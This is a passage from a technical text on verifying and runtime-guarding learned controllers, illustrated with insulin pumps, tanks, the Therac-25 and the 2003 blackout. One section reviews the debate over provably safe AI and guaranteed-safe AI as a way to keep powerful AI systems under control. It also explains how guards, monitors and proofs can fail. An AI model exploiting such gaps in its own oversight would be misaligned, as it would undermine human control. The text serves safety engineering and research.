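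Insulin specifications have similar problems. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) gives an example specification for insulin delivery that requires glucose to stay between 70 and 200 mg/dL at all times. Bagheri and colleagues list a stricter version with an upper limit of 180. Participants using the Virginia network spent about 14% of their time outside the stricter range, so a verifier with an accurate model would have to reject that controller, even though it performed well in its trial.

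A formula can also be weaker than the rule it is meant to express. To test the rule that insulin lowers glucose, Bagheri and colleagues in one case started with readings between 212 and 230 mg/dL, added a large insulin dose, and required the predicted glucose after 30 minutes to be at most 230. A network could therefore pass this test even if it predicted that glucose would rise from 212 to 229.

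Requirements can also be worded wrongly. One in their list, as printed, has the controller give more insulin while glucose is below a target level. They presumably meant that it must not. A verifier given the printed version would reject a controller that correctly withheld insulin.

Developers can catch some of these errors by testing the specification. They can check whether a controller that does almost nothing satisfies it, and whether records of treatment that clinicians consider good violate it. They should also show clinicians examples of behaviour that the formula permits, since few clinicians will notice a missing condition in a formula.

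### Whether proofs can cover the physical world

The gap between model and patient is also central to a wider dispute about AI safety. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that powerful AI systems should act on the world only through software and hardware with proofs of safety. No system can prove a false statement, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof takes little computation, so people would not need to trust the system that produced it. They also claim that physical and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They expect most of the software to be ordinary code, because they consider the inner workings of large networks too messy to verify.

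*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task among a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. In the vancomycin study, the drug equations are the world model, the concentration limit is the specification, and Marabou and Rocq together are the verifier.

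Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof applies to symbols rather than to the world. He argued that nobody can model a human body or measure its starting state precisely enough for strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that one group of biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. For dosing, a change in the patient's kidney function is a much more likely problem.

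Nora Ammann, a co-author of Dalrymple's, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that a guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it includes everything the real system might do. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could let it into a human cell, rather than simulate a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

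Other replies narrow the claim. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark expected a safety board to list the permitted DNA sequences, rather than a synthesis machine to work out which ones are dangerous. The proof would show that the machine makes only the listed sequences. Similarly, pharmacologists have to choose a safe drug concentration before anyone can prove that a controller keeps to it.

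In his own comment, Hatfield-Dodds rejected the idea that anyone could build models broad enough to be true and still tight enough to be useful. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the programme was less than two years old.

For the worked dose, covering every absorption and elimination rate reduced the largest dose by less than a quarter, so a broad model can still permit useful treatment. But allowing for errors in the sensor and the volume as well reduced it by almost three-quarters, which might leave the patient undertreated. Proving that the drug will never harm the kidneys would be much harder, because it would need a reliable model of how that harm occurs.

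Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids, not for chatbots. By that standard, limits on drug concentration are a reasonable target where staff can measure the drug often and accurately. The liquid level in a distillation column may be a better target because it depends mainly on how much material enters and leaves, which engineers can measure or bound.

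## Limiting a learned controller with a simpler verified one

Proving a network safe can take days of computing or fail altogether, and retraining the network invalidates the proof. Engineers can instead add a runtime guard, a simpler component that can overrule the network during operation. If they can prove that the guard keeps the plant safe whatever the network does, they don't have to prove anything about the network.

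### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper (Crenshaw, 2008). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple trusted controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two runs the plant. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The trusted controller doesn't have to do the high-performance controller's job and may only be able to close a valve or stop a vehicle.

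The proof is about recoverable states. A state is recoverable if the trusted controller can take over there and keep the plant within its limits from then on. In the earlier cruise-control example, these are the states from which the car can still brake in time. Engineers have to prove two things:

1. From any recoverable state, the trusted controller keeps the plant in recoverable states.
2. If the monitor leaves the network in charge, the plant will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the network does.

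Together, these statements make the recoverable states an invariant. The second statement covers every command the equipment can carry out, so the proof would hold even if the network produced random numbers, and it remains valid after the network is retrained. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless treats a guard as a supplement to some confidence in the main controller, not a replacement for it.

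The main controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. The US Air Force had begun installing a guard less than two years earlier, and it levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### A tank with a slow valve

Suppose a tank must never fill above 10 m. Its level rises by at most 0.2 m per minute, a monitor checks it once a minute, and the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close. The trusted controller simply closes the valve.

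In the worst case, liquid keeps entering at the full rate until the valve has closed, which adds 0.4 m. The highest recoverable level is therefore 9.6 m. The monitor has to act earlier than that, because the level can rise another 0.2 m before the next check. The general rule is

threshold = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + closing time)

which gives 10 − 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 9.4 m. If the level is just under 9.4 m at one check, it is under 9.6 m at the next, and the valve can still close before it reaches 10 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique: shrink the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one time step.

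The threshold depends heavily on the equipment.

| Equipment | Guard must act at |
|---|---|
| As described | 9.4 m |
| The level gauge may read 0.1 m too low | 9.3 m |
| The monitor checks every 5 minutes | 8.6 m |
| The valve takes 10 minutes to close | 7.8 m |

### Correcting single actions

Simplex switches control of the whole plant from the network to a simpler verified controller. A shield checks each action the network proposes and replaces only those that fail the check. A safety filter selects the permitted action closest to the one the network proposed.

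Many filters use a version of the barrier functions described earlier. Suppose that a fast pump replaces the slow valve, so that the inflow u can change at once. Let x be the level, u_net the inflow that the network proposes, and 10 − x the remaining margin. Each minute the filter solves a small optimization problem:

minimise |u − u_net|

subject to 10 − (x + u) ≥ (1 − γ) × (10 − x)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the margin the plant may use in one step. The condition simplifies to u ≤ γ × (10 − x). With γ = 0.1 and the level at 9 m, the largest permitted inflow is 0.1 m per minute, so the filter would reduce a proposed 0.15 to 0.1. At 9.5 m it would allow only 0.05. The level therefore approaches the limit more and more slowly instead of triggering a sudden shutdown.

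A predictive filter checks a whole plan. In the slow-valve example, suppose the level is 9.5 m, the valve is half open and the inflow is 0.1 m per minute. If the network proposes leaving the valve alone, the level can rise by 0.1 m in the next minute, then by at most another 0.2 m while the valve closes. The peak is at most 9.8 m, so a predictive filter would permit the action, although the fixed threshold would already have closed the valve.

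*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies such a filter to continuous antibody production. The filter passes on the controller's command if the process can stay within its limits over the planning period. Otherwise it picks the nearest command that makes this possible, with an extra margin for errors in the model. The paper assumes, without proof, that the process remains stable when the filter changes commands.

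Checking plans during operation can also remove the need for a verified backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a guard that checks each backup plan before relying on it and keeps the last plan that passed. The backup can then be a neural network too. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

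An ordinary barrier filter looks only one step ahead, so a small correction now may lead to larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a network to estimate the future corrections that each action would require. The filter still chooses only among actions that satisfy the barrier condition, so a bad estimate can make it less efficient but not less safe. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, the method roughly halved the average amount of correction.

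### Insulin that is still active

The tank's guard works because closing the valve stops the inflow within minutes. An insulin pump can stop just as quickly, but the insulin it has already delivered can take up to six hours to be fully absorbed. If the tank's valve took six hours to close, another 72 m of liquid could enter after the guard acted.

A guard for insulin therefore has to count what is still active from earlier doses. Leaving aside food and background insulin, a simple rule is

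largest dose = (glucose − lowest safe glucose) / (fall per unit) − active insulin

Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL, the floor is 70, each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and 1 unit is still active. The largest dose is 110/40 − 1, or 1.75 units. A guard that ignored the active unit would allow 2.75 units, and glucose would fall to about 30 mg/dL.

The rule can also produce a negative answer. At 120 mg/dL with 2 units active, glucose is heading for 40 mg/dL even if the pump stops now. No insulin dose is safe, and the patient needs sugar. The guard should have acted earlier, as with the tank.

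Stopping the pump is also only a temporary fallback. A tank's valve can stay closed indefinitely, but a person with type 1 diabetes can die within days if they get too little insulin. The guard therefore needs a limit on how long it withholds insulin and a plan for what to do when it reaches that limit.

### GlucOS

In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) describe an insulin system that runs on an iPhone and puts limits on a neural network. They reason that all correct dosing methods deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period, because the total depends on how much glucose the body has to absorb. A network that anticipates meals should therefore differ from a simple controller mainly in when it delivers insulin.

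Every five minutes, the network and a simple PID controller each compute an insulin rate. The software adds up how much more insulin the network has delivered over the past three hours than the PID controller would have. It limits this excess to three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin, which is 2.4 units for someone who needs 0.8 units per hour, and reduces any dose that would exceed the limit. If the network doses for a meal the patient doesn't eat, the glucose the body keeps producing should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

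The limit seems to have a weakness because it covers a moving three-hour window. A faulty network could use up the allowance again in the next window, and so keep delivering insulin at the normal background rate on average, even if the PID controller's output were zero.

A separate check compares the patient's glucose with the level the software predicts from the insulin given. If glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the software stops delivery. After two hours of this, it alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing. Another check makes sure the pump's driver software sends only the doses the main program ordered.

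Venugopalan and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to verify the code that calculates and limits doses. The app is written in Swift, so they translated the code by hand, line by line, and used unit tests to check that the two versions agreed. The proofs apply only to the Dafny version, so a translation error could still affect the app. The team found nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms. The bugs were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings, which interacted with the dosing code in subtle ways.

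The team also proved that the check on falling glucose holds for the patient's actual glucose if the sensor stays within its manufacturer's error bounds. These proofs are about the software and don't show that a patient's glucose stays in a safe range.

The team tried the limits on 21 virtual patients. The table shows time in range, and its last column gives the share of the network's advantage over the PID controller that remained with the limits on.

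| Virtual patients | PID controller | Network alone | Network with limits | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88% |
| Adolescents | 81.98% | 85.23% | 82.38% | 12% |
| Children | 77.31% | 86.60% | 85.42% | 87% |

Venugopalan and colleagues then made the network output ten times the right dose. Without limits, the virtual patients' blood glucose was below 70 mg/dL all the time, which would probably have killed real people. With limits, they spent an average of 78.22% of their time in range. The paper gives no average for time below 70 mg/dL in this test, which would be a better measure of safety than time in range.

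The evidence from real use is limited. Seven people took part, but six used only the app's low-glucose warnings. The seventh used the learned dosing, and the results cover one week. His time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% on the PID controller, and he spent no time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.67%. One week of data from one person isn't enough to establish that the network caused the improvement.

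Bob's data are more useful for showing how often the guard acts. The two controllers agreed 33.0% of the time. The software used the network's command 39.9% of the time and the PID controller's 27.1%. In a later 90-day period, the check on falling glucose was violated 9.0% of the time, but never for more than 65 minutes in a row. Bob and the team reviewed the five longer episodes from the most recent week, and exercise explained all of them. Computation took only 19 milliseconds of a 4.3-second dosing cycle.

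### Bad readings and wrong models

A guard cannot correct a sensor error that it shares with the network. If the tank's only gauge sticks at 9 m, the network keeps filling the tank, and the guard does not stop it because the reading stays within the guard's limit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this as a common-cause failure. A plant can add a separate float switch that closes the valve by itself, and industrial standards require independent protection of this kind for serious hazards.

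People who use insulin systems usually wear one glucose sensor. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports that Abbott recalled some lots because a small number of sensors could give falsely high readings. Such a reading would cause both a network and its guard to allow too much insulin. The GlucOS check on falling glucose might miss the error, since it only detects glucose that drops faster than expected, and the proof doesn't cover a sensor that exceeds its error bounds.

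Falsely low readings make a guard withhold insulin that the patient needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2025 that some Libre 3 sensors gave such readings, which could lead users to skip doses or eat too much carbohydrate. The American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths in total. Although these notices aren't specific to automated dosing, they show how much harm a single faulty sensor design can do.

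When a system has several sensors, the filter can require its condition to hold for every state that the readings make plausible, as *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) proposes. If one tank gauge reads 9 m and another reads 9.4 m, the filter uses 9.4 m and allows an inflow of 0.06 m per minute instead of 0.1. In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a similar method kept a drone out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

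An error in the plant model is just as serious. If the tank's valve has become stiff and takes 4 minutes to close, a level just under 9.4 m can rise to 10.4 m. In the insulin example, if each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL instead of 40, the permitted 1.75 units take the patient to about 42 mg/dL. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists misplaced trust in sensors and mismatches between models and software among the recurring causes of failure.

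Even careful projects leave gaps in verification. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put a guard around a small network that balances a real pendulum upright on a rotating arm. They computed an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the states they consider recoverable. When they varied the model's constants by 5% and sampled states along that edge, the trusted controller recovered from every one, though they point out that sampling doesn't guarantee recovery from states they didn't test.

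Their monitor also checks the pendulum's present state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could push the pendulum past the point of recovery before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Computing the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. Getting a command from the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so the monitor also checks that each command has arrived on time.

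### Repeated switching and lost performance

If the guard returns control as soon as the plant is barely safe, the network may push the plant right back to the boundary. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) warns that this can cause rapid switching and erratic movement. The usual remedy is a stricter condition for returning control. Nesti and colleagues' guard switches to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1, and back to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1. When they pushed the pendulum hard, the trusted controller steadied it and the network then resumed control. Similarly, the tank's guard could close the valve at 9.4 m and reopen it only when the level falls to 9 m.

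Over-reaction is harder to prevent with insulin because each correction takes a long time to work. Kwon and colleagues tested a shield with fixed limits on glucose and active insulin, and it often made glucose control worse than no shield. Large corrections for high glucose caused low glucose, which led the shield to recommend food, and glucose rose again.

The paper's own shield uses a neural network to predict glucose for up to two hours after each possible action. It penalises actions predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the real limit of 70. If no more than 5% of predictions are too high by more than 10 mg/dL, an action that passes has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose at or above 70 over that period.

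The shield as built is weaker than this result suggests: it makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out. Kwon and colleagues also turned the predictions off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. A further dose in that range could be dangerous, and the patient depends on the learned controller alone to avoid it. Below 60, the shield blocks insulin and calls for sugar, but the sugar helps only if the patient is awake to eat it.

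In simulation, this shield raised time in range by up to 14 percentage points for people with type 2 diabetes who used pumps. The gains were smaller in type 1 diabetes, averaging 4.5 points over eight training methods in the published table, and two methods did slightly worse with the shield. The figure in the text is 6.08 points, which is close to the average without those two. For some methods, the shield also made glucose more variable in type 2 patients without pumps.

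A cautious guard can remove most of the benefit of using a network, as it did for the adolescents in the GlucOS test. Loosening the limits would restore some of that benefit but also allow larger mistakes. If a retrained network triggers the guard more often, the safety proof still holds, but patients spend more time on the simpler controller.

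## Why a failure may not happen again when it is replayed

When a learned controller gives a harmful dose, investigators usually start by feeding the recorded readings back into it to reproduce the failure. If the controller repeats the dose, they can change one reading at a time to see which ones affect it. Sometimes the replay gives a normal dose instead. A failure that people observed but cannot repeat is called a non-reproducible fault, and investigators have much less evidence about its cause.

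A neural network that controls dosing normally gives the same output for the same input, down to the last bit, if its weights are frozen, it is feed-forward (it keeps no memory of earlier inputs), and a single processor core does the arithmetic in a fixed order. Under these conditions, the network is unlikely to be the reason a failure doesn't happen again on replay. Chatbots also use neural networks, but they often answer the same question in different ways, mainly because their software chooses words partly at random, a step that a dosing network usually lacks.

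In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three different processor designs. The classifier processed 1,000 pictures, one calculation at a time. The four boards gave identical outputs for every picture, although they did not all run the same software version. So if a replay disagrees with the record, something probably differed between the two runs.

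### The order of addition

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation. Single precision, a number format that many networks use, keeps 24 binary digits. Around 100 million, it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The order of a sum therefore affects the answer:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A neuron adds up many weighted inputs. To save time, processors often compute several partial sums at once and then combine them. How the inputs are grouped depends on the processor and on the kernel, the routine that does the arithmetic. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra changed only the kernel on one board, all 1,000 outputs changed, though the classifier's label for each picture stayed the same. On average, the first 15 of the 23 stored fraction bits still matched. A similar change to a dose of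 1.48 units per hour would alter it by about 0.00005 units per hour.

Graphics processors (GPUs) add further variation. A single GPU typically gives the same result from run to run, but two generations of GPU may add numbers in different orders, and their makers do not document some of the internal rounding (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). Results can vary even on one machine if it uses atomic operations, which let parallel parts of a sum join in whatever order they finish, or software that picks its algorithm automatically (*Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026). On shared servers, the order of addition can also depend on how many requests arrive together, as *DiFR* (2025) explains for language models. An investigator who replays a pump's readings on a laboratory workstation may therefore get outputs that the pump never produced.

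Such differences are harmless unless a value is close to a threshold. Suppose a meal detector triggers a dose when its score reaches 0.5. If the pump computed 0.50001 and the workstation computes 0.49999, the replay contains no meal dose, and a simulated patient's glucose will differ from the recorded values from then on. Investigators can stop the difference from spreading by giving the controller the recorded reading at every step, whatever dose the replay produced.

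Whole numbers avoid the problem, because adding them in a different order gives the same total as long as every partial sum fits in its storage. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their classifier to 8-bit integers, and its outputs were identical on every board and with both kernels. They identify one exception, a type of instruction on some PC processors that stores partial sums as 16-bit numbers and caps them at 32,767. An integer network has coarser weights than the original, so its makers would have to test and verify the integer version itself.

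### What rounding does to proofs

Most verifiers prove a property of an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, but the device runs a version that rounds them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed images that image classifiers mislabeled because of rounding, although a verifier had ruled out such images.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and unsound for the deployed one. For example, a verifier that works in double precision computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 correctly as 1, but a controller that works in single precision computes 0. If the specification requires a positive result, the verifier will prove that the controller meets it even though the controller does not.

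A verifier could instead model the rounding, but it would need the order of every operation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging trained networks, does not record this order. Szász and colleagues also argue that a proof that models rounding takes far more computation.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, rounding also explains why some counterexamples in the 2025 verification competition failed on different hardware, a problem they had not seen in earlier competitions. A developer should not dismiss such a counterexample, because the network is within a rounding error of breaking the rule and may break it on a different chip or with a slightly different input.

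A safety margin solves the problem for many dose limits. The small dosing network described earlier never exceeds 3.4 units per hour, so a proof that it stays below 4 leaves a margin of 0.6, far larger than rounding errors in the fifth decimal place. A proof that it never exceeds 3.4 would leave no margin for those errors.

In a closed loop, however, small errors can add up. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall. If the robot is p metres away and chooses its speed v every T seconds, any speed with p − Tv ≥ 0 is safe in exact arithmetic. At the wall it has to stop, so even the slightest error in speed causes a collision. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the robot can creep forward a little after every decision. The tank in the previous section would have the same problem if its closed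 valve leaked and it had no drain.

The remedy is to let the robot reverse. If δ is the largest possible error in its speed, it must choose v so that

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

With T = 1 second and δ = 0.01 m/s, a robot at the wall has to back away at 0.01 m/s or more.

Teuber and colleagues use this approach to prove controllers safe for unlimited time if errors in sensing, calculation and actuation stay within stated bounds. A tool called Daisy then generates code whose rounding error is within the calculation bound. The code uses fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of binary places. With ten places, cutting off the rest loses at most 1/1024 per operation.

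The cruise-control envelope from the VerSAILLE method was re-examined and had to be changed because it did not tolerate output errors from a controller that can choose any acceleration in a range. Near the envelope's edge, a car must brake at almost full strength, so slightly weaker braking can cause a collision.

### Timing between programs

Most controllers run several programs at the same time. One might read the sensor while another computes the dose and a third drives the pump, and they exchange data through shared memory. In a race condition, the result depends on which program accesses the data first.

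The previous section's rule for the largest safe insulin dose allows 1.75 units at 180 mg/dL with 1 unit still active. If the guard reads the amount of active insulin a few milliseconds before the pump's program adds that unit to the total, the rule allows 2.75 units. In a replay, the program will almost always add the unit first, and the guard will appear to work.

The best-known examples come from conventional software. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by the Canadian company AECL, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

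In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected it and started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered far too little radiation, so she continued the treatment. But the patient had received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose, and he died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing a Malfunction 54, then suggested an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

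The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They eventually found that the error appeared only if she edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to reproduce it at will. The next day an AECL engineer phoned to say that he couldn't reproduce the error, and he succeeded only after Hager told him that the edits had to be made quickly.

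Leveson and Turner trace the fault to programs that shared data about the treatment. One set the beam, and another moved the turntable that held the equipment for each type of treatment. Setting the magnets took about 8 seconds. If the operator changed the type of treatment during that time, the turntable moved to its new position, but the beam kept its old settings.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses, mostly when new students were learning to use the machine, because separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

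A manufacturer that cannot reproduce a fault may fix the wrong thing. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) recounts that after an earlier overdose at Hamilton, AECL could not reproduce the error and guessed that a switch had failed. AECL redesigned the switch circuit and told users that the changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The machines in the later accidents already had the new circuit.

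Hager could find the fault because it occurred twice at one hospital, with an operator who remembered her keystrokes and could repeat them. Investigators could then use the code to work out what the keystrokes had done. A patient who is asleep while using an insulin pump can't give such an account. If a race condition gave a network an outdated reading, the network would compute a dose that suited that reading, probably without any error message. Investigators would find nothing wrong in the network's weights, so they would need a record of the values it received.

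### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, for failings that included poor training and untrimmed trees near its lines. One direct cause was that the company's alarm software had stopped working without any alert. The utility's operators did not know that lines were failing, and they discounted phone calls warning them.

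The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how GE Energy, which made the software, found the fault. A small team read through about a million lines of code. They could reproduce the failure only by inserting delays while feeding alarms into the program. About eight weeks after the blackout, they found that two processes could write to the same data at the same time, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The two writes could overlap only during a window of milliseconds.

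The software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. By the 3/n formula, that record rules out only failures that occur more often than about once in a million hours. GE later sent a fix to more than 100 utilities. If each ran one system continuously, a failure at that rate would occur about once a year among them.

GE's engineers had the source code and could slow the program down until a gap of milliseconds became easy to hit. Reading the code and slowing it down would also work for the ordinary software around a learned controller. A fault in the weights is easier to reproduce, because it recurs whenever the same inputs do, but harder to explain, because no line of code accounts for it and slowing the network down does not change its output.

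### Corrupted memory and processors

Hardware can change a number without reporting an error, for example when a cosmic ray or a weak memory cell flips a single bit. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the small dosing network, h1 is multiplied by a weight of 0.4. Flipping the last of that weight's 32 bits changes it by about 0.00000003, but flipping one bit in its exponent changes it to 1.6. With glucose 40 mg/dL above target and rising by 5, the dose then becomes 4.48 units per hour instead of 1.48. This exceeds the limit of 4, which was proved for the original weight.

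If the pump restarts and reloads its weights from permanent storage, the error disappears and every replay gives 1.48. A defective processor can be even harder to detect. It may make errors only in certain operations or only when it is hot, so a replay on another device will look normal.

Makers can detect changed weights with a checksum, a short number computed from all the weights that almost always changes if any of them does. A device could easily check a network of a few thousand weights this way before every dose. A second processor that repeats the calculation can catch miscalculations, which a checksum does not. If both processors add in the same order or use integers, their answers should match exactly. Otherwise engineers have to allow small differences, and could miss a small hardware error as a result.

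### Hidden memory and continued learning

Many controllers carry information from one step to the next. The integral term of a PID controller, for example, depends on a running total of past errors. Suppose the integral gain is 0.01 and the total was 50 an hour before the failure. An investigator who replays the last hour from a total of zero will get doses that are 0.5 units per hour too low throughout. Recurrent networks, which feed some of their internal values back in at the next step, have the same problem, and the stored values usually have no obvious meaning.

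Restarting a device can destroy this information, or fail to clear it when necessary. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that when FirstEnergy's main alarm server failed, the alarm program moved to the backup server while still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Staff then restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms stayed frozen. A backup dosing controller that copied the memory of a failed one could similarly inherit its fault.

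If a controller keeps learning while in use, the version that failed may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates, and repeating the training may not recreate it. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights produced a very different trained network. A rounding difference early in training could plausibly have the same effect.

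Exact retraining is possible if the software controls the arithmetic. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that fixes the order of operations so that different hardware gives the same result. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training run that outsiders can audit step by step on ordinary computers. For a small controller, saving the weights after every update is easier. Daily copies of the miniature AIDANET network, at about 11 kB each, would take 4 MB a year.

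### What nobody measured

Sometimes the controller repeats its dose exactly, but investigators can't recreate the patient's condition. In the earlier insulin example, the largest permitted dose became dangerous when each unit lowered glucose by more than the value built into the guard. The records of such a patient and an ordinary one could be identical up to the moment of the dose. Exercise, illness or a partly blocked infusion tube can change how the patient responds to a dose without affecting the earlier readings. In a distillation column, the hidden difference might be the composition of the incoming liquid or dirt on the trays.

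Physical evidence can help explain a failure if someone keeps it. In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment with a Therac-25. The slots in the machine's blocking trays could have caused the pattern, but the hospital had discarded the trays by the time staff recognised the reaction as abnormal. Staff X-rayed her heating pad, found that its wires did not match the stripes, and recorded the cause as unknown. They recognised that she had been overdosed only after a second overdose at the same hospital about a year later.

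Leveson and Turner write that nobody can determine exactly how much radiation the Therac-25 victims received. When different clinics recreated the fault, the dose varied enormously because the software had adjusted the pulse rate differently on each machine. Insulin pump users normally throw away old sensors and infusion sets, which may be the only evidence of a false reading or a blockage. Manufacturers could ask them to keep both after a severe episode of low glucose.

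### What to record

An exact replay requires more than a list of readings and doses. The device, or the maker's files on it, should contain:

- the weights and all the surrounding software, with a checksum to confirm which versions were running
- the processor model, the mathematical library and the kernel in use
- user settings and every change to them
- each input as the network received it, in full precision
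- the controller's stored memory at the start of the record and after every restart
- the seed of any random number generator
- the time and order in which programs read and wrote shared data
- the network's output, any change the guard made, the command to the pump and the amount delivered

Engineers should log the kernel that actually ran, which may not be the one they requested. In one of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's experiments, the software accepted a request for one kernel but used another without reporting it, so they had to exclude those runs from their evidence. *EigenAI* (2026) lists the hardware generation, the mathematical library and the software that runs the network as separate sources of variation, so a record that omits any of them may not be enough to reproduce a failure.

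If the record of each step takes 1 kB, enough for 250 single-precision numbers, the storage needed depends almost entirely on how often the controller acts.

| Controller | Steps a day | Data a day | Data a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump, every five minutes | 288 | 288 kB | 105 MB |
| Distillation column, once a minute | 1,440 | 1.4 MB | 526 MB |
| Fast industrial loop, 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) | 86.4 million | 86 GB | 32 TB |

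Storage is therefore no obstacle for insulin pumps or slow chemical processes. For the fast loop, engineers could keep only the latest hour of data, which takes 3.6 GB, and save it permanently whenever the guard intervenes. They would lose the evidence if the trouble began more than an hour before the guard intervened, or if the guard never intervened.

Another option is to record only the inputs and occasional copies of the controller's memory, then recompute everything else. With 20 single-precision inputs per step, this reduces the fast loop's data to about 7 GB a day. This method works only if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, and it cannot reveal a hardware error unless the device also records its outputs.

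Recording takes time, so it can hide a race condition or expose one. GE's engineers reproduced the alarm failure by adding delays, and logging added after an accident also causes a delay. Makers should build the recording in before they test the controller and leave it on in use, so that the controller's timing is the same in testing and in use.

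## Finding the cause of a learned controller's failure

A successful replay shows that a failure can recur but doesn't identify its cause. Root-cause analysis is the search for a cause whose removal would have prevented the failure and will prevent others of the same kind. "The pump delivered too much insulin" may explain why a patient collapsed, but the manufacturer can't tell from it what to change.

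### Where the usual methods stop

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards. Engineers write "patient receives an overdose" at the top and the events that could lead to it underneath, joined by "or" if any one is enough and by "and" if all are necessary. Suppose a pump sticks open once in 10 million hours, a controller orders an overdose once in 10,000 hours, and a guard misses one such order in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the overdose rate is

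10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work in the opposite direction. They list the components, write down how each could fail, and determine how each failure would affect the whole system.

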